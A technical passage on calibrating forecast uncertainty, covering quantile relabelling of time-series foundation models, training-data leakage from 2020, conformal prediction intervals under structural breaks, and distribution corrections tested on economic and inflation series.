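A simple way to correct a miscalibrated model is to relabel its quantiles using past outcomes. If 30% of outcomes fell below the 10% quantile, the forecaster relabels it the 30% quantile. The study fitted such corrections on the earliest 20% of each dataset's forecasts and tested them on the rest. The most common method, isotonic regression, reduced the pooled error by 37%. When the researchers drew the 20% at random from the whole period instead, the reduction was 67%. Fitting the correction only on the past, as forecasters must in practice, therefore left almost twice as much error.

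The obvious explanation is that the models' errors changed over time (drift). Random selection takes some forecasts from every period, so the correction is fitted partly to the conditions in which it is then tested. The figures probably understate the effect, because in 11 of the 42 datasets used for this test, even the version based on the past used randomly chosen series, as each series had only one forecast period.

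The effect varied a lot between models. Corrections based on past data removed 58% of Sundial's pooled error, and those based on random data removed 83%. For Moirai-Small, the figures were 9% and 48%. A large, persistent bias like Sundial's is easier to correct from past data than smaller errors that keep changing. This drift occurred in datasets that mostly cover ordinary conditions in fields such as energy and traffic, so corrections based on earlier years could fail much more badly after a break like 2020.

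Relabelling has two other weaknesses that matter for warnings. Like any fixed adjustment, it corrects only the average error, so it can't fix bands that are too wide only when the forecaster issues a warning. It also can't supply tails that the model never produced. If a model outputs only the quantiles from 10% to 90%, and the outer two are relabelled as 30% and 70%, it no longer has an 80% interval. The measured error still improves, because each quantile is judged by its new label in the study.

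Extending the correction to the tails is also risky. The researchers fitted corrections on the 10% to 90% quantiles and applied them to the 1% quantile. Isotonic regression raised the average error there from 7.7 to 10.3 points because it gave the 1% quantile the same label as the 10% quantile. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve, reduced the error to 3.9 points.

### Why 2020 may already be in the model

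Researchers can train a small inflation network on data that stop in 2019, but they can't choose what a downloaded foundation model was trained on. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 such models. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6% had never been used to train any of the models. Datasets also circulate under different names and at different frequencies, so overlaps between training and test data are easy to miss.

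Keeping the test series out of training is not enough, because a shock like the pandemic affects many series at once. Meyer and colleagues showed this using the stock market crash of 2020. They trained two versions of a small network on the same collection of series, including seven stock indices such as Germany's DAX and Japan's Nikkei. The index data ended in December 2019 for one version and in December 2020 for the other. Both then forecast the S&P 500, which neither had seen.

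Up to 1 May 2020, the version trained on the other indices' crash had an average absolute error of about 190, against 217 for the clean version. It did better in eight of ten runs with different random starting values. For the rest of the test period, the two versions' errors were almost identical, at 108.3 and 108.7. The seven indices made up less than 1% of the training observations. The researchers suggest that larger models would be more susceptible, because they can memorise more and their training data are more likely to include related series.

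The experiment measured point forecasts, but the same leak could also make a model look better at warning of uncertainty than it is. Suppose a model has learned from the DAX that a certain pattern in January and February 2020 came before a crash. When a similar pattern appears in US data, the model may widen its band before the crash. Even if the band had the right width, the model would only have recognised an event from its training data, which doesn't show that it would recognise the next shock.

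Revised data are a second source of leakage. The MACROCAST paper by Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) notes that a model trained on final figures has learned from numbers that no forecaster had at the time. Revisions to US output growth average more than 1 percentage point at an annualised rate. Training on final figures could also make uncertainty bands too narrow. If a model learns from final data that its errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, and early figures add independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the true standard deviation in real time is about 2.2 points.

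### A model without either leak

Carriero and colleagues designed MACROCAST to avoid both leaks. It has about one million parameters, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2, and they train it in two stages. They first pretrain it on about ten million artificial series, which contain no real observations. This takes just over a day on one graphics processor. The series include trends, cycles, sudden steps, isolated spikes and switches between calm and volatile regimes.

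They then adapt the model to the US economy separately for each monthly vintage of the data. Using only that vintage, they estimate standard economic models, such as vector autoregressions and factor models, and generate artificial histories from them. They add histories made by rearranging blocks of the real data, then train the network on both kinds for about nine minutes.

Carriero and colleagues tested it on 123 monthly US series from August 1999 to December 2024. Its point forecasts beat a simple autoregression in about 80% of combinations of series and horizon, and overall it matched or beat Chronos-2. For payroll employment one month ahead, its typical error was 25% smaller than the autoregression's. For the typical price series, its error was about 4% smaller one month ahead and almost the same from three months on.

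MACROCAST is the cleanest model for testing whether a forecaster warned of its own uncertainty in 2020, but its paper provides no evidence on this. Although the model outputs quantiles from 10% to 90%, the paper evaluates only the median and reports no interval coverage for any period. It also excludes forecasts for January to June 2020 so that the pandemic doesn't distort the comparison.

The second training stage might even make the model less likely to warn of uncertainty. Of the 2,100 artificial histories for each vintage, 1,200 come from models whose shocks are normally distributed with constant variance. In those histories, a turbulent month doesn't make large shocks more likely in the months after it. The other 900, made from blocks of real data, preserve changes in volatility, and so do some of the pretraining series. Only a coverage test would show which influence is stronger.

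Preparing the model for such a test would take less than nine hours, because each of the twelve vintages from 2020 takes less than 45 minutes. A researcher could then count how many outcomes fell between the 10% and 90% quantiles, and check whether the bands were widest where the errors were largest. Some hindsight would remain, since the designers knew about 2020 when they chose artificial series with sudden steps and spikes, but this would help the model much less than having 2020 in its training data.

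### Accuracy in crises

Other evidence on pretrained models in crises also concerns accuracy. A 2026 working paper by Guerrón-Quintana, Kumar and Liang, described by Carriero and colleagues, compared Chronos-2 with Bayesian vector autoregressions on US data. Chronos-2 was more accurate on average, and its advantage was largest in crises. This may be because it adapts better when old relationships break down, or because of leaks, which would help most in crises. Carriero and colleagues note that none of the earlier studies they review, including this one, avoids both leaks. Training Chronos-2 further on a short macroeconomic sample made most of its forecasts worse.

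*Chronos-2* (2026) reports forecasts of German consumer prices from 2021 to 2025, which include the inflation surge. The model was about as accurate as standard statistical methods when given one price series at a time, and did significantly better when it could use related series together. Most of this period came before the model's first publication in 2025, so the test doesn't rule out contamination either.

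MACROCAST's record suggests that gains in one crisis may not carry over to the next. It forecast the federal funds rate, the main US policy interest rate, much better than the autoregression during the rapid cuts of 2008–09, but did substantially worse during the rate rises of 2022–23.

### Shocks after the training data end

Meyer and colleagues propose a strict rule for comparing pretrained models. Every test observation should be later than the last training observation of any of the models, and the test series should be new. Live evaluation meets both conditions. For example, the M6 forecasting competition scored forecasts of financial assets against prices that did not yet exist when the forecasts were made. Meyer and colleagues also mention two newer benchmarks. TempusBench proposes live evaluation, and Fidel-TS collects its data through restricted live feeds.

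A live benchmark can test a model's warnings of uncertainty only if it stores the predicted distributions, preferably with quantiles well below 10% and well above 90%, and runs long enough to include a shock. For monthly inflation, it would collect only twelve outcomes per country each year. Daily share prices would provide evidence sooner, but mostly about financial shocks.

Researchers can also test models that are already public. Model weights published in 2024 can't have been trained on data from 2025. The original Chronos models date from 2024, so the sharp fall in share prices in April 2025, after the United States announced new tariffs, would be a fair test of them. Anyone could run this test now by giving the models only the prices available on each forecast date.

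Choosing April 2025 because markets fell would still select the test period by its outcome. A better test would run the old model on every trading day since its publication and pick out the days when its bands were unusually wide. April 2025 would count as a successful warning only if the bands had widened before the fall, and false alarms in calmer months would count against the model.

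## Can intervals be corrected during a shock?

If a model's intervals prove too narrow, a forecaster can widen them without retraining the model by adjusting the published interval each time an outcome arrives. The adjusted intervals may then have good coverage even if the model's own uncertainty estimates were poor, so their coverage alone doesn't show whether the model was well calibrated.

### Intervals from past errors

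Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from the size of past forecast errors. For a 90% interval, an economist takes *m* past quarters on which the model did not train, ranks the absolute errors from smallest to largest, and picks the one at position 0.9(*m* + 1), rounded up. With 40 quarters, this is the 37th smallest error. The interval extends that far on either side of the new forecast. If the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, the interval contains the outcome at least 90% of the time, regardless of the model or the distribution of its errors.

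Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, and it fails in a structural break. In *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals*, Oancea (2026) simulated a series whose level jumped and whose volatility nearly doubled shortly before the test period. Coverage of the 90% intervals fell to 52%.

The economist can also divide each error by the standard deviation the network predicted for that forecast, then rank the results. The corrected interval is a multiple of the network's own band, so it still widens when the network predicts more uncertainty. This works for a network that is always overconfident by the same factor. But if the network widens its band too much in a shock, a single multiple can't correct that without also narrowing the bands for ordinary quarters.

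### A working level that moves after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the assumption of exchangeability. They replace the fixed target miss rate *α* with a working level *α_t*, which they update after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$$

Here miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and *γ* is a step size. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.05, each miss lowers the working level by 0.045 and each hit raises it by 0.005. A lower level means a wider interval:

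| Misses in a row | Working level | Share of past errors the interval would have contained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 99% |
| 3 | −3.5% | Infinite interval |

After the third miss, the interval stays infinite for seven quarters, because each hit raises the level by only half a percentage point. If a forecaster missed in the first three quarters of 2020, its intervals would be infinite until the middle of 2022. They would contain every outcome of the inflation surge in that time, but a central bank would learn nothing from them.

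Calm periods instead narrow the interval. After 20 quarters without a miss, the working level is 20%, so the interval is only wide enough to contain 80% of past errors. The interval is therefore unusually narrow if a shock follows.

### What the guarantee promises

Gibbs and Candès proved a limit on the average miss rate over *T* periods that holds for any sequence of outcomes:

$$\left|\text{miss rate} - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}$$

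For 64 quarters, the length of the redesigned inflation network's test, the limit on the gap between the average miss rate and its target is (0.9 + 0.05)/(0.05 × 64), or about 30 percentage points, so a miss rate of 39% would satisfy it. With the step of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used for daily share data, the limit is under 4 points after 5,000 days. For 64 quarters, that step gives a limit above 100 points, which rules out no miss rate at all. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this kind of guarantee weaker than the usual one because it concerns only average coverage over the whole stream of data.

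The protection against too many misses is stronger than the formula implies. An infinite interval never misses, so the working level can't fall below −0.05. Starting from 0.10, it can fall by at most 0.15, so misses can exceed the target number by at most three. Over 64 quarters the target is 6.4 misses, so there can be at most 9, which gives coverage of at least 86%.

### Good coverage from useless intervals

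That protection doesn't depend on the forecaster having any skill. Suppose that every finite interval misses. The forecaster then misses in the first three quarters, in the eleventh, and in every tenth quarter after that, and gives infinite intervals in the rest. It misses in 9 of 64 quarters, so its coverage is 86%, which approaches 90% in the long run.

Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, describe an even simpler way to cheat: predict every possible outcome 90% of the time and no outcome the other 10%. They therefore require correct coverage among all the occasions on which a method used the same cut-off for the errors. This is the interval version of auto-calibration. The forecaster above would fail because its infinite intervals have 100% coverage and its finite ones have none. Their method also guarantees coverage within groups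 the user defines beforehand, such as quarters with wide credit spreads. The guaranteed accuracy improves only with roughly the square root of the number of occasions in a group, so it means little for two or three crisis quarters.

Gibbs and Candès (2022) responded to this criticism with a test in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*. They ran eight copies of their method on the daily volatility of four shares, with steps from 0.001 to 0.128, and gave more weight to the copies that had recently done well. They then grouped the days by working level. If the method had only been making up for past mistakes, coverage would have been too high at low working levels and too low at high ones. Coverage was almost exactly 90% in most groups, so the working level can track real changes in the size of the errors when there are many years of daily data.

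Their charts of coverage over time are less informative about the start of a shock, because each point averages 500 trading days. Ten misses in a row at the beginning of a crash would lower that average by only about 2 points. In their week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 cases in four large US counties, coverage stayed near 90% through several waves. Those averages cover 200 days, long enough to include both the rise and the fall of a wave, so wide intervals while cases fell could offset misses while cases rose.

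### Forty-eight economic series

Oancea's main test compares seven methods, all applied to the same point forecasts, on 48 real data series. These cover inflation in the 27 EU countries and the euro area, 13 US macroeconomic and energy series, and seven daily financial series. Oancea's own method, DRACP, gives more weight to errors from recent periods and from periods that resemble the present. It also divides each error by a predicted error size and tunes its working level automatically.

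For 90% intervals, the interval score in the table is the interval's width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome missed the interval. Ranks run from 1 (narrowest or best) to 7.

| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage on any series | Series below 80% | Average rank, width | Average rank, interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRACP | 89.0% | 80.7% | 0 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| Fully adaptive (several step sizes) | 88.3% | 80.8% | 0 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
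| Adaptive (one step size) | 88.4% | 79.5% | 1 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Strongly adaptive (copies restarted at different times) | 86.8% | 75.0% | 5 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Recent errors only | 84.1% | 65.5% | 16 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Conformal PID (adjusts the width directly) | 82.5% | 65.5% | 20 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Fixed past errors | 78.1% | 52.4% | 22 | 2.1 | 5.6 |

DRACP achieves its reliability with wider intervals. The strongly adaptive method's intervals were about a fifth narrower, and it had the better interval score on 39 of the 48 series. The fully adaptive method looks like the best compromise, since its coverage was not significantly worse than DRACP's and its intervals were usually narrower.

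Chance may explain some of the lowest coverage figures. Most of the inflation series have 84 monthly test forecasts, so 80.7% coverage means about 16 misses. If 48 independent series of that length had ideal 90% intervals, the worst would have at least 16 misses about a third of the time. It would almost never have 21 misses, which is 75.0% coverage.

These figures cover whole test periods, which for most EU countries run from 2019 to 2025, and Oancea gives no separate results for 2020. The evidence on the 2021–23 inflation surge comes mainly from charts for Germany and Romania, which show that DRACP widened its intervals soon after the surge began, while the fully adaptive method reacted later and lost coverage during the transition. Two countries in the same surge provide little independent evidence, and Oancea used final data rather than the vintages available at the time.

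### Counting misses or recognising a change?

DRACP can widen its intervals early, when conditions are unfamiliar, or late, after outcomes have fallen outside them. Oancea removed its parts one at a time to find out which mattered. Without the adaptive working level, which responds to these misses, coverage was off target by an average of 5.1 points per series instead of 2.6. Removing the weights for similar conditions or similar economic regimes changed this average by no more than 0.1 points. Most of the good average coverage therefore came from responding to misses.

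A brief benefit at the start of the surge might still not show up in a seven-year average. Oancea attributes the early widening of the intervals in Germany and Romania to the similarity weights, but it could also have come from the model that predicts the size of the errors, which the rival methods lacked. That model is a random forest, so it can't predict an error larger than any in its training data. It could have given a modest warning in 2020, but not one as large as the inflation network's.

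Poor point forecasts also explain part of the gap between methods. The main comparison used boosted decision trees, whose typical error was about twice that of a linear autoregression. When Oancea repeated the test with the autoregression, the strongly adaptive method's average coverage rose to 89.1%, compared with 90.1% for DRACP. With a neural network's point forecasts, average coverage was 88.3% for the strongly adaptive method and 90.6% for DRACP.

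All these methods work less well at the horizons central banks care about most. For forecasts twelve months ahead, DRACP's coverage fell to 84.2% and the strongly adaptive method's to 78.6%. The outcome of such a forecast is known only a year later, so a method that adjusts only after misses adjusts late. The two methods without an adaptive level had the best interval scores at this horizon. On one series, DRACP gave infinite intervals for up to 17% of its longer-horizon forecasts, and Oancea left these out of the scores.

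### Correcting the whole distribution

Conformal methods adjust one interval at a time, but economists can also correct the whole predictive distribution. If *F* is the original cumulative distribution, the corrected one is

$$\tilde F(y) = \tau\big(F(y)\big)$$

where *τ* is a curve rising from 0 to 1. This is a smooth version of the relabelling that researchers applied to pretrained models: a curve that passes through 0.2 at 0.1 turns the 10% quantile into the 20% quantile. The slope of the curve at the PIT shows how much the correction raises or lowers the density at the outcome.

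A correction learned in calm years can make forecasts worse in a shock. Suppose a forecaster's bands were too wide before 2020, and the PITs followed the hump-shaped density 6*u*(1 − *u*). The matching correction narrows the next band. If prices then fall so far that the PIT is 0.00007, the correction multiplies the forecast density at the outcome by 0.0004 and worsens the log score by 7.8 points. Rumack and colleagues reduce this risk in their influenza forecasts by mixing in the uncorrected forecast. If that forecast had a weight of one third, the correction could worsen the log score by at most 1.1 points.

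Wu and Griffin let the curve change over time in two ways. The first uses past PITs. After each outcome, it shifts the curve in the direction that would most have improved the latest forecast. They run five versions, from one that never moves to one that adapts rapidly, and weight them by recent performance. Like adaptive conformal inference, this part of the method can respond only after there is evidence of miscalibration.

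The other part is a small neural network that chooses an initial curve before the outcome is known. It uses eight features of the forecast's shape, including its median, spread, lopsidedness and tail length. If unusually wide forecasts have tended to be too wide, the network can narrow the next one, which is how an exaggerated warning would be corrected.

In one simulation, Wu and Griffin combined the forecasts of 20 forecasters who switched between close agreement and wide disagreement. The combined forecast became much too wide when they disagreed. The neural network correction improved the log score by about 0.2 in the first period after a switch. The version that used only past PITs gained almost nothing for at least 30 periods, or seven and a half years of quarterly data. However, the simulation ran for about 2,000 periods and the same conditions kept returning, so the neural network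 had earlier examples to learn from.

It would have had no such examples for a forecast as wide as the inflation network's in late 2020. Wu and Griffin convert each feature to its rank among past values, then to the matching point on a standard normal distribution. This stops extreme inputs from producing extreme corrections, but it also discards how extreme the inputs are. After 239 earlier quarters, any width greater than all the earlier ones becomes an input of about 2.9. Two normal forecasts with the same mean, but with standard deviations of 12 and 300 points, would therefore get the same correction, even if the first was about right and the second was far too wide.

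### Results for US inflation

Wu and Griffin also tested their method on a combination of four models that forecast US inflation one quarter ahead. The uncorrected forecasts were too high on average and clearly failed tests of whether their PITs were uniform. All the corrected versions passed. But the PITs remained correlated over time in every version, so past PITs still contained information missing from the forecasts.

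The gains in accuracy were modest. These are the improvements from three corrections based on a beta distribution:

| Correction | Log score | 90% interval score | 95% interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed curve, re-estimated every ten quarters | 0.032 | 0.014 | 0.058 |
| Curve that learns from past PITs | 0.026 | 0.056 | 0.125 |
| The same, with the neural network added | 0.029 | 0.058 | 0.091 |

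None of the log-score gains was statistically significant. Learning from past PITs significantly improved both interval scores, by about 5% and 9%, but adding the neural network made no clear difference. Over a shorter test period of 100 quarters, the fixed curve worsened the log score by 0.068.

The neural network's advantage depends on miscalibration that changes with the forecast's shape. Because the inflation forecasts were mostly too high, they left little room for that advantage to appear. The data end in 2014, so they include the financial crisis but not the pandemic or the inflation that followed.
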